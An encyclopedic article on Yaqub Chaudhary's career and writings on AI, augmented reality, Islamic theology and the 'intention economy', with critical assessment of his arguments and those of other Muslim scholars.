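# Yaqub Chaudhary: career and writings on AI, Islam and the intention economy

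## Who is Yaqub Chaudhary, and how did a physicist come to write about AI and religion?

Yaqub Chaudhary is a scholar in the United Kingdom who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) from the standpoint of philosophy and Islamic theology. Chaudhary studied electronic engineering at Imperial College London, submitted a doctoral thesis in physics there in 2015, and turned to AI two years later as a research fellow at Cambridge Muslim College. From 2023 to 2025 Chaudhary was a visiting scholar at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

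In December 2024, Chaudhary and the historian Jonnie Penn published a paper on what they call the "intention economy", a market in signals of what people plan or want, gathered and influenced through AI. The Times and The Guardian covered it, according to Chaudhary's speaker profile in *Islam and AI*, the programme of an online conference held by the North American Association of Islamic and Muslim Studies (NAAIMS) in November 2025. Before this paper, Chaudhary had written mainly for readers interested in religion and science.

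Large language models and augmented reality recur in these writings. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and respond to language. Chatbots and AI assistants are built on LLMs. Augmented reality adds computer-generated images or sounds to what a person sees and hears around them, as when a phone shows a sofa in its camera's view of an empty room. Virtual reality replaces the person's whole view with a computer-generated one.

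### Imperial College and AlphaGo

Chaudhary did his doctoral work under Donal Bradley at Imperial's Centre for Plastic Electronics from October 2011 to July 2015. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public body, funded it. Plastic electronics uses carbon-based materials, often long chain molecules called polymers, as the semiconductors in screens, solar cells and transistors. These materials are flexible and cheap to process, and chemists can adjust their colour and electrical behaviour by altering the molecule.

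In the thesis, Chaudhary (2015) worked towards a polymer laser that runs on electric current, which researchers had been unable to make since the field's early days. They had been making polymer lasers since the 1990s, but those needed another light source to drive them. Part of the difficulty was that polymers that conducted charge well tended to emit light poorly. Charge moves easily between closely packed polymer chains, but the close packing can also cause them to lose energy that they would otherwise emit as light. Chaudhary measured several families of polymers in search of ones that did both well. Members of one family carried positive charge about ten times as readily as a blue-emitting polymer from another, while re-emitting a similar share of the light they absorbed (61.5 against 65.7 per cent).

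None of this concerns AI, though the thesis's introduction does credit organic electronics with a new class of consumer devices, including smart eyewear and virtual reality headsets, that were "creating new environments of interaction". This is a passing remark in a work about charge transport, so it is weak evidence of where his interests were heading. Four years later, Chaudhary (2019) made such devices his subject in *Augmented Reality, Artificial Intelligence, and the Re-Enchantment of the World*. The paper traces their history from a head-mounted display that hung from the ceiling, demonstrated by Ivan Sutherland in 1968, to the smartphones that had recently made augmented reality available to a mass market. It uses the researcher Ronald Azuma's technical definition, which requires an augmented reality system to combine the real and the virtual, respond in real time, and fit its virtual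 objects into three-dimensional space.

In 2016, between his work in laser physics and that paper, Chaudhary followed live the Go match in which AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a world champion. In AI and Faith's *Interview with Founding Expert Yaqub Chaudhary* (September 2020), he recalled seeing the games as "a pivotal moment in the revival of AI". About a year after the match, the fellowship at Cambridge Muslim College came up, and he took it as a chance to apply his technical training to philosophical and theological questions.

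The match prompted Chaudhary to pursue interests he already had, so it was probably less of a conversion than that account suggests. In the same interview, he says his interest in science, religion and society went back to university. Cambridge Muslim College also described his project as a return to a "long-standing interest" in AI in its entry for him as a new fellow in 2017–18.

Chaudhary returned to AlphaGo in *The Artificialization of Mind and World* (2020), which begins a survey of recent AI with the program and its successor, AlphaGo Zero. The successor learned by playing against itself and beat the earlier version by 100 games to none. The paper also repeats a claim by the writer James Williams that Google had used the same technology to choose YouTube videos that would keep people watching. Chaudhary was therefore interested in what companies do with such systems well before the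 paper with Penn.

### Cambridge Muslim College

Timothy Winter, a British academic and convert to Islam, founded the College in 2009 to promote Muslim education and relate Islamic intellectual traditions to the modern world. It is in Cambridge but is not one of the University's colleges. Its students include graduates of traditional Muslim religious training, who take a one-year diploma, and undergraduates on a three-year degree in Islamic Studies. The names are easy to confuse. CogX's *Yaqub Chaudhary*, a speaker biography for a London technology festival, prints "University of Cambridge" directly beneath the College fellowship.

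The fellowship was part of a scheme funded by the John Templeton Foundation, an American charity with a long interest in science and religion. The foundation's *Research fellowships to rebuild bridges between modern science and Islamic thought* describes the scheme as a way to introduce practising scientists to Islamic thought and theology. Fellows pursued their own projects, could use resources at the College and the nearby University, and met the students in scheduled sessions and over lunch. Chaudhary's project examined recent work in AI, cognitive science and neuroscience alongside Islamic conceptions of mind, reasoning, perception and consciousness.

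Cambridge Muslim College lists Chaudhary as a fellow for three academic years, from 2017–18 to 2019–20. The Templeton grant funded two religion and science fellows a year between 2016 and 2019, so it covers the first two of those years but not the third. Both early papers list the College as Chaudhary's address and appeared in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science.

Chaudhary told AI and Faith that the field of AI amounts to "the technoscientific reclamation of the most ancient questions in philosophy and theology" about what is distinctive in the human intellect. If AI researchers say their work explains the mind, they are addressing questions on which theologians already hold detailed positions, and somebody ought to examine the assumptions on both sides. Chaudhary also thought the existing debate was technically weak, and that many people discussing "AI ethics" had adopted the industry's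 language because they lacked the knowledge to identify its myths. This argument gives scientists with religious commitments a natural role, though Chaudhary made it when just finishing a fellowship designed for such scientists.

AI and Faith, the organisation behind the interview, brings religious perspectives into debates on the ethics of AI. According to its *Yaqub Chaudhary, PhD*, Chaudhary joined in May 2020 and is now an "Advisor". The interview a few months later used the title "Founding Expert".

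### Faculty and the Leverhulme Centre

The next steps are harder to date. *Yaqub Chaudhary*, an undated profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, mentions a recent AI and data science fellowship at Faculty, an AI company in London. Chaudhary worked there on "grounding" LLMs, which generally means tying a model's output to outside data or documents so that it doesn't rely only on patterns learned in training. Chaudhary then did independent research and prototyping in privacy-preserving AI, a family of methods for computing on data without exposing it. Chaudhary therefore had some hands-on experience of the systems criticised in the later papers before writing them.

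The Leverhulme Centre, unlike the Muslim College, is part of the University. It studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI, and is one of the Institute for Technology and Humanity's three research centres, alongside the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The Leverhulme Trust funded it with a £10 million grant, and it has partners at Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley, according to *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a page by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

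A visiting scholar at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is a guest, not a member of staff. The Centre asks applicants for a doctorate, a research proposal and a sponsor within the Centre, according to *Prospective Visitors*, its guidance for visits beginning in October 2024. A committee approves applications. Visits last from a month to a year, and visitors do their research without academic supervision. Under the 2024 guidance, they normally pay £200 plus £300 a month for an email account, use of the University of Cambridge library and invitations to seminars, though the Centre can reduce or waive the fee. Acceptance means that the Centre found the proposal relevant and good, but the visitor's conclusions are not the University's. This was easy to miss once the University presented Chaudhary's paper with Penn as the work of its "AI ethicists".

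Chaudhary's post appears to have ended in 2025. The profile in NAAIMS's programme that November describes the visit in the past tense and dates it "between 2023-25". That is longer than the year the guidance allows for, so the Centre presumably extended or renewed it. However, the same programme lists Chaudhary's talk under the Leverhulme Centre, and in July 2026 AI and Faith's biography still listed Chaudhary as "currently" in the post. The dated profile is better evidence than the talk listing, and the biography seems to be rarely revised, since it describes Chaudhary's research in nearly the same words as the College's 2017 entry. Neither source names a later academic post.

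The Leverhulme profile describes two projects, both part of the Centre's work on the history of AI. The first is about LLMs and their use in areas such as social science research and policy making. Chaudhary aimed to explain the models' historical, political and philosophical background, so that people deciding whether to adopt them in politically sensitive areas could consider more than their performance.

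The other project is a history of graphics processing units (GPUs) between 1990 and 2010. These chips carry out many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers developed them to draw images, but the same ability also suited neural networks, whose training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Chaudhary wanted to know which ideas had gone into the hardware before the AI boom of the early 2010s used it. Chaudhary had already discussed a comparison between the brain and a graphics processor, made by the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in the 2020 paper.

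Neither project has an obvious matching publication. NAAIMS's account of Chaudhary's writings includes nothing on the history of graphics processors. The closest match for the LLM project is the paper with Penn, which came out during the visit, but it is about the buying and selling of people's intentions, which is fairly far from the research and policy uses in the original plan.

Chaudhary's keynote at the NAAIMS conference, "Unprogrammed Computational Revelations", is a closer match to the first project. It took up the same question, where the authority of AI systems comes from, before an audience of scholars of Islam, and it is the most recent public work on record. It opened with AlphaGo again, this time quoting a 2017 remark by David Silver, the program's lead researcher, that AlphaGo Zero had "removed the constraints of human knowledge". The anthropologist Yunus Doğan Telliel summarised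 the talk in NAAIMS's conference report, *Islam and AI* (2026). Chaudhary argued that the same idea now surrounds LLMs, with researchers explaining what the models can do by "emergence", the appearance of abilities that nobody trained for or expected, and investors spending enormous sums in the belief that more will follow.

### Jonnie Penn and the publications

Penn, the only co-author on Chaudhary's main publications, came to AI from history. The University of Cambridge's *Dr Jonnie Penn* lists degrees from Cambridge and McGill University, and a doctoral dissertation, "Inventing Intelligence", on how ideas of efficiency and authority shaped computer science, AI and management science. Penn is now an associate teaching professor at Cambridge and, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Jonnie Penn*, co-directs a master's course in AI ethics and society. The Institute for Technology and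 Humanity's 2026 directory, *Academic staff*, also lists Penn as an assistant research professor at the Leverhulme Centre. The paper therefore paired a visitor who had a physics doctorate and some experience building AI systems with a permanent member of the department's teaching staff who studies how business and computing developed together.

Chaudhary's work appears under two names, so a search needs both. The thesis and both *Zygon* papers were published under Mohammad Yaqub Chaudhary, but by the time of the Leverhulme visit Chaudhary had dropped the first name. *The Future and the Artificial* (2024), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, is signed Yaqub Chaudhary, as is the paper with Penn. The full title and date of the paper with Penn come from *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025), a post on an economist's blog,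 Conversable Economist. The table leaves out shorter pieces and Chaudhary's writing on the use of AI in ecology and climate research.

| Date | Work | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Doctoral thesis on light-emitting polymers | Imperial College London |
| June 2019 | "Augmented Reality, Artificial Intelligence, and the Re-Enchantment of the World" | *Zygon*, vol. 54, no. 2 |
| June 2020 | "The Artificialization of Mind and World" | *Zygon*, vol. 55, no. 2 |
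| 2024 | Chapter on Islam and AI | *The Cambridge Companion to Religion and Artificial Intelligence* |
| 26 September 2024 | "The Future and the Artificial: An Islamic Perspective" | Future of Life Institute |
| 30 December 2024 | "Beware the Intention Economy: Collection and Commodification of Intent via Large Language Models", with Jonnie Penn | *Harvard Data Science Review*, special issue on generative AI |

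## What did the early papers say AI does to our picture of mind and world?

Chaudhary's two *Zygon* papers concern AI and augmented reality. The 2019 paper is about how these technologies might change people's sense of what inhabits the world around them. The 2020 paper is about what happens to mind, world and knowledge when engineers rebuild them as data.

### Bringing the spirits back

The German sociologist Max Weber used "disenchantment" to describe how modern people had stopped explaining events by magic and spirits because they believed they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. The philosopher Charles Taylor later described two features of the medieval European worldview that had been lost. People believed they lived among non-human minds, such as angels and demons, which could help or harm them, and they found meaning in the cosmos itself. Taylor thought either feature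 made atheism untenable. Chaudhary argues that AI and augmented reality can restore both without belief in God, and calls this a secular re-enchantment.

Chaudhary starts from the claim that disenchantment was never completed. He cites the historian Jason Josephson-Storm, who traced magic and the occult through modern scholarship and found that Weber had dabbled in mysticism too. He then uses the work of the sociologist Stef Aupers to explain how calculation, which Weber expected to drive out magic, also lets it back in. Aupers studied computing specialists in 1990s Silicon Valley who called themselves "technopagans", and concluded that people feel awe at machines they can't understand or control and begin to treat them as if they were alive. Chaudhary thought neural networks fitted this well, since researchers struggled to explain their outputs and often prized an algorithm for surprising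 them.

AI then provides the minds, and augmented reality gives them a visible place in the world. At its developer conference in May 2018, Google showed a version of Maps in which an animated fox led the user down the street. The fox reminded Chaudhary of the daemons in Philip Pullman's novels, where a person's soul takes the outward form of a talking animal. The Greek word behind "daemon" originally meant a spirit, good or bad, that went between the human and divine worlds.

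Some designers had made the same comparison. At CogX that June, which Chaudhary attended, the computer scientist Wendy Hall said, "We are building our own daemons". Matt Jones, a principal designer at Google AI, said much the same in a talk and credited Pullman as an influence. A few months later, the augmented reality company Magic Leap described a companion it was developing as "The Spirit".

These remarks are good evidence of what designers had in mind, but Taylor's enchanted world depended on what ordinary people believed. A designer can borrow an image from a novel without anybody taking the product for a spirit. Chaudhary also cites more relevant research, in which children aged six to ten thought voice assistants were more intelligent than themselves, even though the devices couldn't always answer their questions. That suggests that some users do attribute a mind to these devices,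 but not that they attribute spiritual power to them.

Chaudhary expected enchantment to work at several levels:

- People tell stories about virtual worlds and imagine cyberspace as a magical realm full of curious creatures.
- Users feel enchanted by what they see through the device. Those who understand the technology can suspend their disbelief for a while, as at the cinema, while those who don't are more firmly under its spell.
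- As designers augment more places, people come to expect something hidden everywhere and imagine what they might find. This offsets the boredom that comes with familiarity.
- Simulated minds become the non-human agents of a re-enchanted world. Chaudhary considered this the most pervasive form.

Chaudhary writes that the enchantment of using a device is "proportional" to the user's technical knowledge, but his examples imply the reverse. Commercial interests also drive this, because companies want augmented content to hold people's attention.

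The case for Taylor's other feature, meaning in the cosmos, is much thinner. Chaudhary suggests that people may come to believe in a new "chain of being" running continuously from machine to human intelligence, but gives this only a sentence in the conclusion. A scale of intelligence would give people a rank but not the purpose they had in the medieval cosmos.

### How the forecast for augmented reality turned out

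Chaudhary cited a 2017 forecast by the market research firm IDC that augmented reality would bring in more than $160 billion by 2021. The market fell far short of that figure, even though the IDC guide also covered virtual reality. In late 2022, IDC estimated that year's worldwide spending on both at about $13.8 billion.

Chaudhary also quoted a Facebook product manager who expected people to reach the digital layer through "phones today, glasses tomorrow". In January 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed its platform for augmented reality effects made by outside designers. That September it began selling Ray-Ban glasses with a small screen in one lens. The screen shows messages and directions at a fixed spot in the wearer's view, so the glasses don't meet Azuma's requirement that virtual objects fit into three-dimensional space.

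AI assistants did much better, reaching a mass public by 2026, mostly as text and voice with no visible body. The lack of a body weakens the 2019 argument less than it might seem to, since many traditional spirits were invisible. But Taylor's spirits belonged to particular places and objects, and augmented reality was supposed to put the new spirits there. Without augmented reality, talking to a chatbot is more like having an invisible companion than living in an enchanted landscape.

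### Three legacies of Descartes

In a 2020 paper, Chaudhary turned to the picture of reality behind these technologies. Chaudhary uses the word "artificialization" for the process in which digital models replace minds, places and things, and describes it as the undoing of three ideas that the modern world inherited from the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes.

Descartes made the thinking human being the foundation of knowledge. Chaudhary believes the machine is now taking over that position, and he calls the result a "mechanocentric" worldview. One example is a 2017 project to image a fruit fly's whole brain with an electron microscope. The work took sixteen months and produced about 21 million images, though a fruit fly's brain has only roughly 100,000 neurons, compared with about 87 billion in a human brain. Scientists increasingly need machine learning to find patterns in data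 on this scale.

Chaudhary compares AI to Galileo's telescope, but astronomers with telescopes still decided what to look for and what their results meant. The comparison shows that scientists depend on their instruments, which isn't quite the same as handing over their judgment. Chaudhary's remarks about work are better evidence that people hand over judgment, because an employer who lets software screen applicants or monitor staff has handed over some of it.

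Descartes also saw nature as a mechanism, made of passive matter with no purposes of its own. Chaudhary thinks an "informational" picture is replacing this mechanical one. Its strong form, which Chaudhary attributes to the physicist Paul Davies, holds that matter, life and mind ultimately come from information. The weaker form holds only that we can understand both people and machines as information at some level of description.

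The projects that worry Chaudhary require only the weaker form. Replica, an affiliate of Google's urban technology company Sidewalk Labs, was developing a simulated city for planners, with a synthetic population generated from residents' personal data. People can build such a model, and make bad decisions with it, without believing that the universe consists of information.

The third inheritance was the split between mind and matter. If both are information, the split disappears, and humans and machines become one kind of thing. Chaudhary borrows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term "inforgs", or informational organisms, for people in this condition. A stark example is the people who listened to thousands of recordings from Amazon's Alexa and labelled them to improve its speech recognition, doing by hand what the company hoped to automate. But one thing can replace another at a task without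 being the same kind of thing, as a tractor can replace a horse at the plough.

### Does a self-driving car ever meet the road?

Chaudhary argues that an AI system, even one with a robot body, never encounters our world. In a self-driving car, the sensors turn light and distance into data. The software uses this data to build a virtual scene with roads, signs and pedestrians, maps the scene onto the physical street, and chooses what to do based on it. The software would work the same way with data from a simulator, which is why companies can train robots in virtual worlds before moving the software into a physical machine.

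Chaudhary traces many AI failures to this gap. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign, for example, a self-driving car's software may classify it as a speed limit sign. The car then drives past the stop sign because its model doesn't contain one.

Like the car, people may not perceive the road directly. Chaudhary reports a view gaining ground in neuroscience that human perception is a "controlled hallucination", a model of the world that the brain creates. People can also be given false input, just as someone could swap the car's data for other data. The paper describes a Facebook demonstration in which two people in headsets played virtual football in a laboratory, and one of them jumped to block a ball that didn't exist.

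Chaudhary doesn't endorse the neuroscientists' view, and could reject it in favour of an older one, in which the intellect grasps the truth about things. But then the distinction between us and the car would rest on that theory of the intellect, which the car example doesn't support. "Never encounters our world" is also too strong, because the car's model depends on light from the actual street, and the car can hit a person when the model is wrong.

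The argument holds up better as a narrower complaint about who designs the model and who has to live with it. That complaint would stand even if human perception were a model too. In the AI and Faith interview, Chaudhary says that digital systems keep only the attributes of a thing that can be measured and digitised. Engineers and their training data largely determine what a car's software can recognise, and the people crossing the road have no say. The 2020 paper adds that companies are "reformatting" the physical world to suit machines.

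### Vico, opaque networks and Paul Churchland

Chaudhary extends the worry about models to science, drawing on the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico's principle that "The true and the made are convertible", meaning that we can truly know only what we have made. Vico intended this as a limit, because God made nature and we will never know it as God does. Following the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, Chaudhary argues that modern scientists try to get round the limit by imitating nature's processes, and end up knowing their own imitation.

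A neural network that recognises objects about as well as people do doesn't necessarily work the way the brain does, just as two programs can sort the same list correctly by quite different methods. The philosopher Chris Mortensen fairly warned against concluding that it does, which he called "the AI fallacy". Researchers can still use networks to study brains by checking whether a network also makes the same mistakes as people, or predicts brain activity that they haven't yet measured.

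Chaudhary also objects that artificial networks are "as opaque as the natural systems they attempt to model", so building one replaces one mystery with another. This seems to conflict with Vico, because engineers made the networks and so ought to understand them. Perhaps the two views are compatible because engineers make only the training procedure, and the network's abilities emerge without anyone designing them.

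More recent research has weakened the claim of equal opacity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented "Texas" before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, they could record the model's internal activity, change one part and run the same question again, which neuroscientists can't do with a living person's brain. The experiment doesn't answer Chaudhary's point about imitation, because it explains how Claude finds a state capital, not how people do.

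Chaudhary's main philosophical target in the paper is Paul Churchland, who with Patricia Churchland defended eliminative materialism, the view that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a mistaken theory that neuroscience should replace. Paul Churchland describes knowledge as patterns of activity across groups of neurons, shaped by years of learning, and hopes that artificial networks could reproduce these patterns without the limits of biology. Chaudhary points out that, on this account, a believer who witnesses an act of God would simply have a brain that sorts its sensory input differently from a non-believer's.

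Chaudhary draws his reply from two philosophers. Hilary Putnam objected that if we explain away all norms, including truth, there is nothing left to be right or wrong about. Edward Feser argues that Churchland changes the subject by describing physiology in the vocabulary of thought, without showing why a pattern of neural activity should count as thinking any more than the flexing of a tendon should. Feser adds that scientists make assertions and give reasons, so a theory that eliminates the mind also eliminates science.

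Chaudhary doesn't discuss Churchland's 1981 answer to the charge of self-contradiction. Churchland imagined a believer in "vital spirit" who says that anyone denying it must have no vital spirit, and so must be dead. The believer is assuming the theory in dispute, and Churchland thought his critics were doing the same with belief. This is a good reply to the claim that eliminative materialism refutes itself, but it leaves open what would replace truth as a standard for choosing between theories, so Putnam's objection still has force.

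The argument has less force against AI. Engineers can build and use neural networks whatever they believe about minds or souls, and the networks will work equally well. Refuting Churchland would undermine the claim, made by some researchers, that a neural network explains thought, but it would not change the technology.

### Ecology and climate

According to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Chaudhary has also written about AI in ecology and climate research. The profile doesn't name a work, but the reference is probably to "Illuminating Ecology: Transnaturism and the Ecological Crisis", a chapter in *Green Theology* (2024), edited by Lejla Demiri, Mujadad Zaman and Tim Winter. The book came out of a conference of Muslim and Christian scholars in Cambridge in March 2019. Winter, the founder of Cambridge Muslim College, helped to organise it. "Transnaturism"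 seems to be a coinage modelled on "transhumanism", the movement to enhance human beings through technology.

The index to Demiri and colleagues' volume outlines the chapter's subjects. The early pages cover AI, machine learning and climate change, and mention DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis. The chapter then turns to Descartes, and after him to monism, the doctrine that everything is ultimately one substance, and Ernst Haeckel, the German zoologist who coined the word "ecology". Arthur Tansley and Eugene Odum, who developed the idea of the ecosystem, come next, followed by Floridi and Vico. The sequence suggests that Chaudhary was applying the 2020 argument to the natural world, with Haeckel's monism as a forerunner of the belief that everything is information.

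Chaudhary told AI and Faith in 2020 that in some sciences a "veil of artificiality" hides nature completely, so that researchers study only an artificial version of it. Climate research is hard to reconcile with this view, because researchers compare their artificial models with measured temperatures and rainfall, which can prove a model wrong.

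## What does Chaudhary draw from Islam about AI, and who disagrees?

Chaudhary judges AI by a much older account of intelligence than the one AI researchers use. Aristotle began it, and Muslim thinkers developed it, including the eleventh-century philosopher Ibn Sina (Avicenna in Latin) and practitioners of kalam, or Islamic theology. As Chaudhary describes it in the 2020 paper, human beings have a rational soul, which gives them an intellect that can grasp abstract concepts and a will that can choose. The intellect exists to reach the truth, and the will exists to choose actions that fit the truth about what human beings are for. Because God is the ultimate truth, the highest use of the intellect is to know God, and the highest use of the will is to act on that knowledge.

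AI researchers usually mean much less by "intelligence". Chaudhary quotes one definition of it as "just knowing a lot about the world" and using that knowledge flexibly to achieve goals. The definition allows any goals and doesn't mention life or consciousness, so engineers can hope to build intelligence without either. On the older account, this is impossible because intelligence is a power of a living soul.

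Chaudhary's point about the intellect's purpose doesn't by itself show that machines lack one. People who use their intellect to plan a robbery still have it, so a machine's indifference to God wouldn't prove that it had none. Chaudhary needs a further reason to think that only a soul can grasp concepts. Ibn Sina offered one, arguing that an abstract concept has no size or parts, so nothing that takes up space can hold it. But that argument would rule out the brain as well as the computer, and it leaves open whether God could give a machine a soul.

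### Tawhid, shirk and the Cambridge chapter

Tawhid, the central doctrine of Islam, is the oneness of God, who has no partner or equal. Shirk is the sin of giving to anything else what belongs to God alone, most obviously by worshipping a statue. Mohammed Gamal Abdelnour is a theologian with posts in Oxford and at Al-Azhar University in Cairo. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology* (2025) also counts it as shirk to treat anything else as all-knowing, all-powerful or the final moral authority. He adds a subtler form from the medieval theologian al-Ghazali, "hidden shirk", in which people who worship only God come to depend on something else in matters of ultimate concern.

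Beth Singler and Fraser Watts included Chaudhary's chapter *Islam and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in a volume they edited, *The Cambridge Companion to Religion and Artificial Intelligence*. The publisher's summary and two readers' accounts outline the chapter. According to the summary, Chaudhary treats AI as an attempt both to understand human intelligence and to exploit it for commercial or political purposes. He sets out Islamic monotheism and where it differs from the other Abrahamic faiths on questions about AI, gathers a "sparse" literature, and describes some uses of AI in Islamic settings.

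It also covers the Muslim world's part in the prehistory of AI. Its references include al-Jazari's medieval book of mechanical devices, a thesis on the alchemical creation of life, and two papers on Ibn Sina's "flying man", a thought experiment in which God creates an adult floating in empty space with no sensations. Ibn Sina thought this person would still know that they existed, and concluded that the soul's awareness of itself doesn't depend on the body.

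In *The Ethics of Everything*, a review of the *Companion* for AI and Faith, the scholar Mayuri Patankar reports that Chaudhary treats reason as a disciplined way of coming to recognise God, and that he thinks talk of AI threatens this order by treating reason as independent of God. Abdelnour summarises the argument similarly and adds that Chaudhary fears people will rely on algorithms where they should rely on God, though he accepts limited uses such as tools for reciting the Qur'an. Chaudhary advises AI and Faith, so the review isn't fully independent, but Abdelnour, who disagrees with him, describes much the same argument.

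It's doubtful that relying on algorithms means relying less on God. A farmer who trusts the weather forecast can still pray for rain. Abdelnour thinks merely using an intelligent tool isn't shirk, and that much of the fear about it comes from science fiction. The danger begins when people take an AI system's answers as absolute moral guidance or as a verdict on their fate, for example in spiritual advice or matchmaking.

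This test is more useful than Chaudhary's broader warning, in his interview with AI and Faith, that people who hand over judgment to AI ascribe something like divine foreknowledge to it. A bank that uses software to predict who will repay a loan may treat an applicant unjustly, but it probably regards the prediction as a rough guess.

### Pharaoh's sorcerers and the golden calf

In the September 2024 essay for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhary draws two comparisons from the Qur'an's account of Moses. In the first, Pharaoh's sorcerers make their staffs and ropes look like living snakes, which helps to convince people of Pharaoh's power. Chaudhary compares AI researchers to the sorcerers because they make lifeless things appear to have minds. The trick works only if the audience doesn't see how it is done, and with AI the unseen parts are the data centres and the people around the world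 whose labour goes into the systems.

The point about labour is the strongest part of the comparison, and it doesn't depend on theology. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Islamic research organisation Yaqeen Institute, also describes how technology companies outsource content moderation and model training to workers in developing countries, who have to look at traumatic material, often without adequate psychological support.

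The comparison works less well for what AI systems do. The sorcerers' ropes only seemed to move, but a program that produces working software really does produce it. Any illusion would be about whether there is a mind behind the work. Chaudhary also leaves out the next part of the Qur'anic story, in which the sorcerers see that Moses's staff is no trick, declare their belief in his God and defy Pharaoh's threat to kill them. They can tell the difference because they know the craft, which suggests a better role for AI engineers than the essay gives them.

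The second comparison is with the golden calf. While Moses is away on the mountain, a man known as al-Samiri persuades the people to melt their gold into a calf that seems to low, and they worship it. Chaudhary likens the gold to human culture. He says AI companies break books, art and other works into "undifferentiated amalgamations of tokens", the small units of text or other data that models process, and recast them as systems that some people then revere.

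This comparison overstates the harm to the works themselves, since melting a bracelet destroys it but a book survives being used as training data. It also understates the harm to the people who made them, because al-Samiri's followers gave up their gold willingly, while AI companies have often used people's work without asking.

A bigger difficulty is that the Qur'an mocks the calf's worshippers for not noticing that it couldn't answer them, whereas a chatbot can, as Chaudhary acknowledges at the start of the essay. That criticism therefore doesn't apply to worshipping a chatbot, and Chaudhary has to rely on tawhid itself, which forbids worshipping a created thing however well it talks.

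Chaudhary's evidence that people revere AI is a 2023 article in *The Atlantic* about OpenAI, where the chief scientist had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The chant is good evidence of fervour among some of the people building these systems, but weak evidence that reverence is common among people who use chatbots for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

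### What would a right to refuse require?

The institute asked its religious contributors what a positive future with AI would look like. Chaudhary objects that this question treats AI as inevitable. He answers that in a positive future, people would keep "the option to say no", individually and collectively, "without any disadvantage". This right would cover AI in infrastructure, devices, products, services and institutions.

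It would first require disclosure, since nobody can refuse a system they don't know about. It would also require an alternative, such as a person to read the job application or a bank clerk to consider the loan, at no extra cost and without a long wait. Somebody would have to pay for running both. European Union data protection law already gives people a narrower right not to be subject to some important decisions made entirely by machine, with exceptions that include decisions necessary for a contract.

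The condition "without any disadvantage" is the hardest to meet. If AI lets a translator's competitors work twice as fast, a translator who refuses it will lose business even if nobody punishes them for refusing. Removing that disadvantage would mean compensating the translator or restricting the competitors. Collective refusal can also conflict with individual choice, as when a school bans a tool that some of its pupils want.

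Individuals can't refuse some systems on their own. In the 2020 interview, Chaudhary mentions the algorithm that downgraded British students' exam results that summer. In England it adjusted the grades teachers had proposed, partly according to each school's past results. A student couldn't usefully opt out, because the purpose was to make grades comparable across the country. After protests, the government abandoned the algorithm for everybody. Chaudhary's word "collectively" is therefore essential, although he doesn't explain in the essay who would decide or how.

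AbuTaleb and colleagues offer more of a procedure. They use a branch of Islamic jurisprudence concerned with weighing benefits and harms, and distinguish three situations:

- When two good uses of AI compete for the same money, what is obligatory comes before what is merely recommended, and wider benefits before narrower ones.
- When every option does harm, people should choose the least harmful.
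- When one system does both good and harm, preventing the harm normally comes first. The model is the Qur'an's verdict on wine and gambling, which have some benefit but greater sin.

If an AI system could improve children's education but risked exposing them to harmful content, protecting them would take priority. No benefit can justify an action that Islamic law clearly forbids. The paper would also hold developers liable for foreseeable harm, as Islamic law traditionally did with doctors.

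The Yaqeen paper describes the adoption of AI as "inevitable", an assumption Chaudhary rejects. Calling it inevitable seems inconsistent with the authors' complaint that Muslim scholars responded to social media too late and took its spread for granted. The authors want jurists to judge a technology's purpose and design from the beginning, which would allow them to reject it outright. But this method depends on developers accepting Islamic law or a state enforcing it. Chaudhary's proposal is vaguer but could appeal to more people, because non-Muslims may also want to be able to refuse AI.

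Abdelnour wants Muslims to answer "yes, but" to AI, and warns that "A theology that only says 'no' to technology becomes irrelevant". This doesn't quite contradict Chaudhary, since people who can refuse AI can also accept it. The two differ mainly over where to begin. Abdelnour considers regulation necessary but starts with individual users, who should examine their intentions and ask what AI is doing to them. That may help someone who is becoming too dependent on a chatbot, but it does little for someone applying to an employer that uses software to reject applications.

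### Corporate power and extreme risk

Chaudhary told AI and Faith in 2020, "my position is not against digital technology or AI". Chaudhary objected to companies that use AI to insert themselves into every interaction to manipulate people and extract something from them. One example was data brokers, whose information helps others influence what people buy, refuse them credit or raise insurance premiums for people who are already ill.

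Chaudhary also criticised "ethics theatre", in which organisations pretend to follow ethical principles, and attributed it to the technically weak debate about AI. In the essay, he accepted that AI techniques can use computing resources effectively, but suggested that the way they order the world may itself create or widen inequalities of power.

In the same interview, Chaudhary called uploading minds to computers, merging with AI and the technological singularity "pseudoscientific distractions". The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and transforms human life. He accepted that these ideas deserved some discussion, but thought many of the issues would disappear once people looked more closely at the technology.

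Muhammad Faruque takes predictions that humans will merge with machines and overcome ageing more seriously as a subject. Faruque (2025), in *Immortality through AI?*, devotes a chapter to an Islamic critique of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who makes these predictions. This seems a reasonable subject for a theologian, since Kurzweil makes promises about death, which religions also address. By 2024 Chaudhary had moved closer to this approach. His 2024 essay describes Pharaoh as having an "immortality project" and attacks the ambition to fill the cosmos with computational life, but it treats that ambition as an ideology rather than a likely future.

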